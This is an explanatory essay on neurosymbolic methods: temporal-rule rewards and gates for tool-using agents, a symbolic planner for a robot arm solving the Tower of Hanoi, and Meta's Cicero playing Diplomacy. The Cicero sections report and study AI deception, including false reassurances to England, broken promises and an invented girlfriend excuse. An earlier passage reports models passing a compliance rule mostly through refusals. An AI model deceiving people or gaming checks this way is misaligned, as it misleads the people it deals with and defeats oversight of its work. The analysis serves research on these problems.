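Suppose the airline has three rules. Getting the passenger's yes before cancelling has weight 3, checking the fare before quoting a refund has weight 2, and logging the reason has weight 1. In the first attempt, the agent gets the yes but skips the fare check and quotes the wrong refund. One call is missing, so d is 1:

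0.5 · (1 − 2/6) + 0.25 · 0.1 + 0.25 · e^(−1) ≈ 0.45

In the second attempt, the agent never asks for confirmation and makes one unnecessary call, so d is 2, but it quotes the correct refund:

0.5 · (1 − 3/6) + 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · e^(−2) ≈ 0.53

The second attempt gets a higher reward, although it broke the most important rule. GRPO then magnifies the difference. If the 16 attempts were split evenly between these two, their advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0.1 and 0.9. The first attempt gets the higher reward only if the weight on compliance rises above about two thirds, with the rest still split equally. The weights therefore determine how much following the procedure counts relative to the outcome, so it helps to work through a few such cases before setting them.

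*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, avoids trading outcome off against process by giving each a separate pass-or-fail mark. This works well for evaluation, but GRPO needs a single number for each attempt, and rewarding only attempts that pass on both counts would bring back the problem of groups in which every attempt fails.

### What the model learned

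Elkoussy and Perez held back two templates from training and also tested the model with unfamiliar tool names, such as "verify_checksum" instead of "tool_a". The full benchmark has longer tasks, with up to 50 calls.

| Test set | Tasks | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained templates, new values | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Same, with extra calls added to some tasks | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.619 → 0.769 |
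| Unseen templates | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Unseen tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |
| – simplified version in training | 120 | 30.0% → 73.3% | 0.616 → 0.878 |
| – shares parts with training | 210 | 4.2% → 49.5% | 0.525 → 0.724 |
| – no counterpart in training | 30 | 13.3% → 46.7% | 0.606 → 0.724 |

On unseen templates, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points, from 3 correct answers out of 39 to 18, and compliance rose by 17.5 points. With unseen tool names, accuracy rose by about as much and compliance by 12.5 points. This is good evidence that the model learned more than fixed sequences of names, but the samples are small. Elkoussy and Perez treat the tasks with no counterpart in training as their strongest evidence of a transferable skill, but all of those tasks come from a single template.

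Some templates did not improve. The worst result was on small nested loops, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3% and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had passed almost vacuously, with short traces that skipped the loop. But it is hard to see how such traces could produce the right number on six of seven tasks and satisfy nearly all the rules on order and counts. Training may have damaged a skill the model already had, although seven tasks are too few to tell. On another template, accuracy stayed at 14.3%. On two more, accuracy rose slightly but compliance fell, by 0.015 and 0.202. On the full benchmark, the trained model still got no correct answers on tasks that combine nested loops with branching.

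The experiment also doesn't show how much the temporal rules contributed, because Elkoussy and Perez report only one trained model, with all three terms in its reward, and don't compare it with a model rewarded only for correct answers. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) makes that comparison for logic puzzles. It uses a solver to reward each reasoning step that is valid, consistent with the earlier steps and not already implied by them. On one set of puzzles, this raised accuracy by up to 15.43 points over the best model trained on final answers alone. So checking the steps can help a lot, at least where the rules of the puzzle determine which steps are valid.

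### Reward machines and other uses of logic in training

Rewards for doing things in the right order are older than language-model agents. A reward machine is a small diagram of states, with arrows for events and a reward on each arrow. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) traces the idea to 2018 work by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues. A reward machine for the airline might move from "start" to "fare checked", "confirmed", "cancelled" and "refunded". *RLAF* (2025) includes one that gives 5 points for each subgoal reached in the right order, subtracts 1 for an attempt out of order and adds 10 at the end.

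The machine's states serve as a memory. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current situation and action, but whether a cancellation deserves a reward depends on what the passenger said earlier. An agent that can see the machine's current state has the information it needs. This memory is less useful to a language model because the earlier conversation is usually still in its input, but the model could benefit from the timing of the rewards. A reward machine can penalize a premature cancellation at the step where it happens, whereas AgentLTL scores the finished trace and GRPO gives every call in it the same advantage. If the rest of the trace is good enough, training also reinforces the premature cancellation.

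AgentLTL evaluates temporal formulas directly, without translating them into machines. This is an advantage because, as Brozovich and colleagues point out, the translation can take doubly exponential effort in the worst case. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does compile rules about tool calls into such machines, but it uses them only for gating and scoring and leaves training to future work.

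Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, put the rule into the training loss instead of the reward. The loss is

L = α·L_φ + (1 − α)·L_D

where L_D measures how badly the model predicts recorded behaviour and L_φ is lower when its own predicted sequences are more likely to satisfy the rule φ. The model therefore gets a direct signal about how to change its probabilities and doesn't have to stumble on a compliant sequence first. The method also handles "eventually" rules, which an ordinary gate cannot enforce. So far they have tested it on navigation tasks, not on language models.

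Other researchers reward valid reasoning in ordinary language. In an example from *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), a model concludes that Alex has no access because Alex is not a manager, when Alex has access as an engineer. The paper's method makes the model state the premises and logical rule for each step, so that a program can check it. Like AlphaProof's reward, this one depends on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, while AgentLTL's depends on what the agent did and in which order.

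### Enforcing the rules during a run

Elkoussy and Perez also tried the rules as a gate on seven larger models that they had not trained. In the baseline, the models ran freely and AgentLTL scored them afterwards. With block-and-warn, the gate blocked a violating call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. With soft-block, the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each cell gives compliance and accuracy over 360 runs:

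| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
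| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The other two, which started with the highest scores, fell slightly. Elkoussy and Perez's compliance figures show soft-block as the worst setting for three models, although they say it was the worst for four. It had the lowest accuracy for five, which is unsurprising, since a run that ends early rarely produces an answer.

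The accuracy results for block-and-warn are less encouraging than the paper's summary suggests. Average accuracy rose by about 2 points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved enormously. The other five models got worse. In its free runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94.4% of the time but satisfied the rule on overall sequence only 15.3% of the time. Under block-and-warn, it satisfied that rule 66.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. The interruptions evidently harmed its answers, even though many of the violations they stopped would not have.

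The gate may also have been stricter than the scoring. More than 90% of its interventions concerned arguments (L2) or overall sequence (L3). Under the scoring definitions, an agent can't permanently break either kind of rule partway through a run, because it can still make the missing call or repeat the sequence. Some blocked runs might therefore have ended in full compliance.

Models rarely used the option to repeat a blocked call, doing so in about 4% of cases when the block concerned arguments and 1% when it concerned sequence. An airline checking live bookings would probably remove the option anyway, because repeating the call doesn't make a cancellation without consent acceptable. Forced termination would also be dangerous there, because stopping between the cancellation and the refund would leave the passenger without the flight or the money.

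### The rule and its purpose

All these results come from tasks with a known correct trace. The rules for each task contain most of its solution, including which tools to call, how often and in what order. The distance term then rewards closeness to that one trace. An airline's policy is much looser. The agent can ask for the reason before or after it checks the fare, but a rule set derived from one good conversation would penalize one of those orders. The arithmetic tools also never fail or return anything ambiguous.

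In practice, domain experts would have to write the rules, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study how mistakes in them affect training. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead generates compliance checks from written manuals. This avoids relying on a single correct trace, but translating the manuals into checks can introduce errors.

Even when the rules are written correctly, training can produce a model that follows them without serving their purpose. Elkoussy and Perez found a mild version of this problem without any training. They asked models where functions and classes were defined in 16 software repositories. Their rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in something the model had read. An answer of "I don't know" names nothing, so it passes. When told to answer only from what they had read, the models gave more passing answers, but refusals made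 up 71.4% of Gemma-4-31B's passing answers and 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's. A refusal is better than an invented file name, but a reward based on this rule alone would treat it as equal to a correct, well-supported answer.

During training, compliance, accuracy and closeness to the correct trace all rose together, which Elkoussy and Perez take as evidence against this kind of failure. The joint rise suggests the model wasn't giving up correct answers to gain compliance. But all three are part of the reward, so they cannot reveal a problem with something the reward leaves out.

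Much of what an airline wants from its agent is hard to put into such a reward. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a conversational agent given written instructions for guiding people through reflection exercises. The agent kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. It was also supposed to challenge people gently, but did so only 1.2% of the time. AgentLTL could easily reward the scripted ending, but a rule for gentle challenges would need a custom test, and someone would first have to define what counts as a gentle challenge.

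## A robot arm that plans with symbols

In AgentLTL, the model chooses each step and the rules check it. A symbolic planner can instead choose the whole sequence of steps, leaving neural networks to handle perception and movement. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid of this kind with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The Tufts University researchers tested both systems on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a simulated robot arm.

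### The puzzle as a planning problem

Three blocks stand in a stack on the left of three areas, with the largest at the bottom. The arm must rebuild the stack on the right, moving one block at a time and never putting a larger block on a smaller one. Classical planners usually read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. With the blocks numbered from smallest to largest, the problem could look like this:

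- Objects: blocks 1, 2 and 3, and the areas left, middle and right.
- Initial state: 1 is on 2, 2 is on 3, and 3 is on left. Block 1, middle and right are clear, meaning that nothing is on them.
- Action move(b, x, y), which takes block b from x to y. Its preconditions are that b is on x, that b and y are clear, and that y is an area or a larger block. Its effects are that b is on y and no longer on x, that x becomes clear, and that y stops being clear if it was.
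- Goal: 3 is on right, 2 is on 3, and 1 is on 2.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. The shortest plan for n blocks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks take 7 moves and four take 15. The shortest plan starts by moving the smallest block to the right when there are three blocks, but to the middle when there are four.

### Scores and energy

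Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of π0, an open-weight VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. One version always received the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received the steps of a correct plan, such as "Pick the blue block", one at a time. Half of the training episodes were complete three-block games, and the rest started from other legal arrangements.

The hybrid's training data contained only demonstrations of picking up and placing a block, with no solved puzzles. An image detector estimates where the blocks are, a planner works out the moves, and small networks carry them out.

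| | VLA, one instruction | VLA, given a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 300 episodes | 300 episodes | 50 demonstrations |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Success, single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success, three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success, four blocks (unseen) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block episode | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

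The paper reports 50 evaluation episodes per setting, but 95% of 50 is not a whole number, so at least some of the rates must come from a different number of episodes. The differences between the rates are too large for this to matter much.

Training the hybrid took about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, while fine-tuning a VLA took roughly 19, about 80 times as much. In the three-block game, the hybrid used about a tenth of the VLAs' energy. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives this figure as 5%, which does not appear in the paper. The training comparison leaves out the energy Physical Intelligence used to train π0 before fine-tuning, although one such model can serve many tasks.

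### Where the advantage came from

Most of the three-block gap seems to come from handling the blocks, not from planning. A system that succeeds at 87% of single moves would complete seven in a row about 38% of the time (0.87⁷) if failures were independent. At 99% per move, it would do so 93% of the time. These figures are close to the observed 34% and 95%. The calculation is rough, because many of the VLA's runs failed early and most of those that got past the first few steps finished. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute its failures mainly to inaccurate movements. Other robots also succeed less often as tasks get longer. In a set of simulated tasks in *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long manipulation tasks, a low-level control policy working alone succeeded 89.6% of the time with one subgoal and 17.2% with eight.

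The VLA that received a correct plan is stronger evidence for the same point, since it never finished a game. In the four-block game, it was told to put the smallest block in the middle but moved toward the right, as in the three-block game. It had apparently learned a habitual movement that the instruction could not override. The hybrid uses a method from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), in which the symbolic action determines which inputs each controller receives. A controller that must put block 1 on the middle area receives only the positions of those two objects relative to the gripper, so it has less opportunity to learn such habits. The symbols therefore helped with movement as well as with the order of moves.

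A data mismatch may also have put the VLAs at a disadvantage. The standard fine-tuning script for π0 applied a conversion meant for absolute positions, but the Tufts data already recorded relative movements. Duggan and colleagues left the conversion on and say that turning it off does not change the overall trends.

### How much structure the hybrid received

*Beware of headlines touting impossible AI benefits, analysts warn*, a news article about the study, quotes a critic, Goryunov, who objected that someone still has to write all the rules. Matthias Scheutz, who leads the Tufts laboratory, replied that the system learns them. He is right that nobody wrote the size rule, but people supplied a good deal of structure in other ways.

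In the method of Lorang and colleagues, a person labels each demonstrated skill and matches pictures that show the same arrangement. This produces a graph in which each node is an arrangement and each arrow is a skill that leads from one arrangement to another. A solver then searches for the simplest set of facts and actions that would produce a graph of the same shape. It assumes that the graph is complete, so it treats a missing arrow as a forbidden move. If no arrow ever puts a larger block on a smaller one, the solver can infer the size rule from that absence. The VLAs had no such graph and had to infer the rule from games in which nobody broke it. The solver could also forbid a legal move that people forgot to include, although Lorang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it worked well despite missing arrows.

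The task suits planners almost perfectly. Three blocks have only 3³ = 27 legal arrangements and four have 81, so the search is trivial. The rules are exact, and the cameras capture everything that matters. Nobody else moves the blocks, whereas the game-playing agent Cicero has to plan among players who negotiate. Duggan and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with explicit procedures, such as industrial assembly, where they expect hybrids to be more reliable and to need less data and energy. Commenting on the headlines about energy, Scheutz said the team was "targeting a special case".

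In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus takes the study as support for Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that language models solve small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but fail on larger ones. The three-block result doesn't support his claim that VLAs also work fine on small versions, because the model lost two thirds of those games, mostly through clumsy movement. The four-block result supports him better. Marcus also concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built and says he would like a general system that can work out what each situation needs.

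The advantage may well shrink on messier tasks. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA that breaks each instruction into a sequence of basic actions and keeps track of which one it has reached. On a real arm, with randomly placed objects, it succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for an ordinary VLA. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the one from 34% to 95%. The two experiments use different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the messier setting. A planner also has no advantage until a person or program can describe the situation in the planner's vocabulary, and "the kitchen is tidy" is harder to define than "block 2 is on block 3".

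### Language models paired with planners

Language models offered a way to write those descriptions. In LLM+P (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a person supplies the available actions in PDDL. The language model reads a problem in ordinary language and writes its objects, initial state and goal in PDDL. A classical planner finds the plan, and the model translates it back into ordinary language. If the model leaves out part of the goal, the planner's solution is correct only for the part that the model included.

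*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) extends this idea to images. A vision-language model looks for the facts that matter to the task and writes the problem file, and a search program solves the problem. Depending on the model's size, the system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3–97.8% in ALFWorld, two simulated household environments. These tasks are more varied than the Tower of Hanoi, but the action rules are still explicit.

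LLM-Modulo (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles by having the language model propose a complete plan and outside critics test it. One critic might check preconditions and effects, while another checks a time limit. Soteria, for example, checks plans against company policy. If a critic rejects the plan, the model receives the objections and tries again. A sound critic rejects every plan that has a fault it covers, however unreliable the model is. The model's quality still determines how many attempts it needs and whether it finds a valid plan.

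Kambhampati and colleagues built this loop on the premise that language models cannot plan reliably on their own. That was a fair description of models at the time, but it quickly became outdated.

### Frontier models without a planner

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 new planning tasks in PDDL, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models had no tools, and the planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced every name of an action, object or relation with a random string. This doesn't affect classical planners, because they don't use the meanings of names.

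| System | Solved, familiar names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best model solved slightly more tasks than the best planner when the tasks used familiar names, and slightly fewer when they didn't. The results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the best planner solved 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

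Disguising the names does not completely rule out memory. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning that it often recognized four of the domains, including Sokoban, by their structure. However, with disguised names it solved seven fewer tasks across those four domains and seven fewer across the four it never recognized, so recognition doesn't explain its score. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had models write Python programs to solve any problem in a domain, and found that meaningless names sometimes improved the results.

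In a small test within the Tufts study, Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the initial and final arrangements, explained the rules and asked for a plan. GPT-5 gave a shortest possible plan in 84% of 50 cases and an invalid plan in 16%. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable planners, which is reasonable if the arm would act on every plan. A 16% error rate would be much less of a problem if a validator checked each plan and the model could try again when one failed.

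In the larger comparison, Corrêa and colleagues also used a validator, a program called VAL, to check every plan and discard the invalid ones, so they in effect tested a single round of LLM-Modulo. A language model may return a wrong plan that looks finished, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan. Planners are also still clearly better when the task demands the shortest plan, and they typically take seconds on one processor core, while running DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The case for a separate planner now depends more on its guarantees and lower computing requirements than on whether language models can plan.

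### How a valid plan fails

Neither a planner nor a validator can detect that its description of the world is wrong. Suppose blocks 2 and 3 are stacked on the left and block 1 is in the middle, but the detector reports block 1 on the right. The planner's shortest solution starts by moving block 2 to the middle, which is empty in the reported state. Every precondition holds in that state, so a validator approves the plan. The arm then puts block 2 on top of block 1 and breaks the size rule on its first move.

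An error in the action model can do the same with perfect eyesight. Suppose the description of "move" omits the effect that the destination stops being clear. Starting from the full stack on the left, the planner now finds a solution in five moves, although the puzzle needs seven:

1. Block 1 to the middle.
2. Block 2 to the middle.
3. Block 3 to the right.
4. Block 2 onto block 3.
5. Block 1 onto block 2.

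The second move puts block 2 on block 1, but in the model the middle is still clear. A validator that uses the same model accepts all five moves, and running the planner again produces the same mistake.

The airline agent could fail in this way if its action model omitted a side effect of cancelling. Suppose a passenger wants a later outbound flight but the same return. The agent plans to cancel the outbound flight and book another, which is valid if cancelling affects only that flight. If the airline's system also cancels the return, the passenger is left without a flight home.

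Even with the right state and a complete action model, the arm can drop a block. Lorang and colleagues found that their system failed only when a skill did not have its expected effect, never because of an error in reasoning. In their published algorithm, the planner runs once and the arm then carries out the steps in order. Checking the scene and replanning after every move would catch a dropped block and might reveal an error in the action model. This method works less well for the airline, because by the time the agent notices the missing return flight, someone else may have bought the seat.

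## Cicero: a planner and a language model that negotiate

Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Unlike the Tufts robot arm, Cicero had to plan around six other players, whose moves depended partly on what it wrote to them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a planner that chose the moves with a language model that negotiated.

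In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs, making promises that aren't binding, and then all submit orders at the same time. Two units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs another player's unit to support an attack.

### From planned moves to messages

The planner and the language model communicated through intents. An intent is a list of orders, in the game's notation, for the sender and the recipient of a message. For example, "NTH S BEL - HOL" means the fleet in the North Sea supports the unit in Belgium as it moves to Holland. If the intent included this order, the language model might offer the owner of the Belgian unit help in taking Holland.

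The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. The game records contained no intents, so Meta trained another network to label each message with the moves the two players would make if the conversation ended there. Lies would have spoiled these labels, because a liar's orders don't match the message. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explain that, to find likely lies, the team calculated how probable a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. They removed the 5% of turns where it was most probable from the labelling network's training data. On 194 test messages, the final labels matched the content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

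During play, the planner supplied the intents. Cicero's half of the intent was the move it currently planned to make. For the recipient's half, the planner chose the best move for Cicero among those the recipient was likely to accept. Two expert players from the team judged messages written for 126 situations. When the language model was given intents, 92.9% of its messages were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83.3% when it was given only the board and the conversation.

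Several filters then checked each message. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected 53% of messages in live games. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, but in a test it caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent. A third filter estimated how the recipient would respond and removed some of the messages that would hurt Cicero's plan, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack.

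### Keeping the planner close to human behaviour

Meta trained the planner by reinforcement learning, but trained the language model only to imitate people. The planner's networks played games against copies of themselves, without any messages, and learned to propose moves and to estimate each player's final score from a position.

Agents trained only through self-play can make poor allies for people. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier agent, superhuman in a two-player version of the game, did badly in games with several people because it had learned conventions they didn't share. A model trained only to imitate people can instead be misled by false messages. In one position, an imitation model playing England gave a 94% probability to sending its army to Norway. Russia then wrote "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England hadn't agreed to this.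 The model then gave an 85% probability to sending the army to Belgium. People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model had learned only that thanks and agreement go together.

The planner therefore used a method called piKL, which balances the value of a move against how likely a person would be to make it. Let Q(a) be the expected value of move a, τ(a) the probability that a human player would choose it, and π(a) the probability the method assigns to it. For a fixed forecast of the other players, piKL maximizes

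Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π ‖ τ)

which is the objective used in RLHF with human play in place of the starting model. To find the best π, define

π\*(a) = τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ) over all moves, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ·log(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ·log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels τ and leaves

λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π\*)

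The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice. Each move's probability is therefore proportional to its human probability times e^(value/λ).

Suppose people choose a safe move with value 0 80% of the time, and a bold move with value 1 the other 20%. With λ at 1, the safe move's weight is 0.8 and the bold move's is 0.2·e ≈ 0.54, so their probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40. With λ at 0.2, the bold move's weight rises to 0.2·e⁵ ≈ 29.7, and the probabilities become about 0.03 and 0.97. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.72.

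To predict another player's moves, Cicero ran 256 rounds of this calculation, adjusting its own moves and the other player's to each other. It used a range of λ values from 0.001 to 0.3 (before scaling them to the situation) to allow for both players who mostly follow habit and those who mostly pursue points. The human probabilities came from a network that read the conversation, so a message could change the forecast. But if a proposed move was bad for the player asked to make it, the value term reduced its probability, which protected Cicero against tricks like Russia's.

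Staying close to human play can also make an agent stronger. In Diplomacy without messages, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher. With λ at 0.001, piKL beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human moves. An agent kept close to human play can still use unusual strategies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Diplodocus, a related Meta agent for the game without messages, often played Germany as a naval power, which experienced players would usually avoid.

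Whether Cicero counts as symbolic is disputed. The supplement mentions "symbolic reasoning" in one passage, but it lists the networks that propose and evaluate moves as deep-learning models. The planner, however, searches over explicit orders and uses the exact rules of the game to work out their effects, and Mättas and colleagues count a plan as a symbolic representation. Cicero fits the definition of a hybrid used here, but its explicit rules cover only how the game works, and none requires it to keep a promise.

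### Forty games against people

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. A player's score is proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold at the end, and the scores in each game add up to 100%, so an average player would get about 14.3%.

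Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Nine people had higher averages, but six of them had played only one game. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The opponents didn't know that one of the players was a program. The website told users that the site took part in AI research, but Meta identified Cicero only after the experiment. Brown and colleagues defend this by pointing out that in an earlier experiment without messages, some people tried to find the agent to attack it. No message sent during the games suggested that anyone suspected Cicero of being a program.

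These results don't measure how much the conversation contributed, but comparing Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any talk in the same turn suggests a modest benefit. The number of supported moves that Cicero and another player actually coordinated rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players.

In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0% with intents and 35.5% without intents or filters. Cicero sent more messages without filters, and Brown and colleagues attribute the higher score to a weakness of the imitators, which became friendlier the more messages they received, whatever the messages said. The simulations therefore don't show whether intents help against people.

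### How an honest message becomes a broken promise

Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, plans to leave the English Channel and tells England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack, the planner calculates that attacking is now better, and the fleet stays. The message matched the plan when Cicero sent it, but England relied on it and it turned out to be false. The system did not require Cicero to send a correction.

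The planner gave some weight to earlier messages. It chose the move a with the highest Q(a) + λ·log τ(a), where Q(a) was the move's expected score and τ(a) was the probability that a human would play it given the conversation. But for Cicero's own moves, λ was only 0.003. If people in this position would leave the Channel 95% of the time and attack 5% of the time, the preference for leaving is worth 0.003·log(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009. Cicero would therefore break its promise if attacking raised its expected score by one percentage point. Brown and colleagues say that the small λ made the agent favour consistency with its dialogue when several moves had similar values.

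For speed, Cicero used a separate machine for the conversation with each player, and only messages from that player interrupted it. Cicero could therefore send England a message based on a plan that Germany's latest message had already made outdated.

### The charge of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, use Cicero as a leading example of an AI system that learned to deceive. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* quotes Park as saying that the system had learned to be just that. The evidence, set out in the preprint *AI Deception* (2023), comes from transcripts of Cicero's games:

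- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards reported to Germany that they were ready to attack.
- As France in another exchange, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After ten minutes offline, it explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

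Meta itself described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Bakhtin and colleagues say that basing messages on the planned move maximizes honesty, but acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, also says that it generally would not lie about what it was doing, and gives a strategic reason for this design.

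The troop-free area is easy to explain as a change of plan, but the language model invented the girlfriend. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the model made up details about personal life, which human players often mention, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. An intent contains only moves, so it could not have prevented the claim about a girlfriend.

The North Sea case is harder to reconcile with Meta's account because Cicero made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. One possible explanation, which Bakhtin and colleagues mention as a problem, is that people rarely announce an attack to its victim, so the language model had few examples of what to write when the intent was hostile. Meta's attempt to exclude lies would not have helped much, since it applied to the network that labelled messages, and the language model still imitated conversations that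 contained lies. The filter that removed messages harmful to Cicero's plan may also have made reassuring ones more likely to get through.

The North Sea messages were deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition. Park and colleagues also dispute a claim, which they attribute to Cicero's developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. That claim is hard to defend, since the planner would attack an ally whenever this raised its expected score enough. But the transcripts don't show that Cicero planned a fake alliance in advance, as Park and colleagues describe. The planner considered how dialogue affected moves in the current turn, not how dialogue might build trust to exploit later. The intent that Cicero computed just before it reassured England would be better evidence of what it was planning.

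### Counting broken commitments

Three examples don't show how often Cicero misled people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and told the people beforehand that they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of the games. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 player slots, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

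Before each negotiation, the researchers asked the human players which moves they planned to make, and they logged Cicero's intents as its planned moves. A parser then translated messages into formal statements about moves. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move but left it out of the final orders, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the initial plan.

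| | Broken commitments, share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People thus broke commitments more often than Cicero, and were about twice as good at persuading each other. However, only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of those it should have found. The program also looked back only one message and could not detect a false offer of alliance, so it would probably have missed the North Sea case. Cicero's low rate is evidence that it usually followed through on specific moves, but it is little evidence about whether Cicero kept the vaguer assurances in Park and colleagues' examples.

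People, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, recognizing five of the 45 deliberate lies they told each other. Knowing that they faced a program may have made them more suspicious. It may also have made them less honest, since they marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won more through strategy than through communication. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

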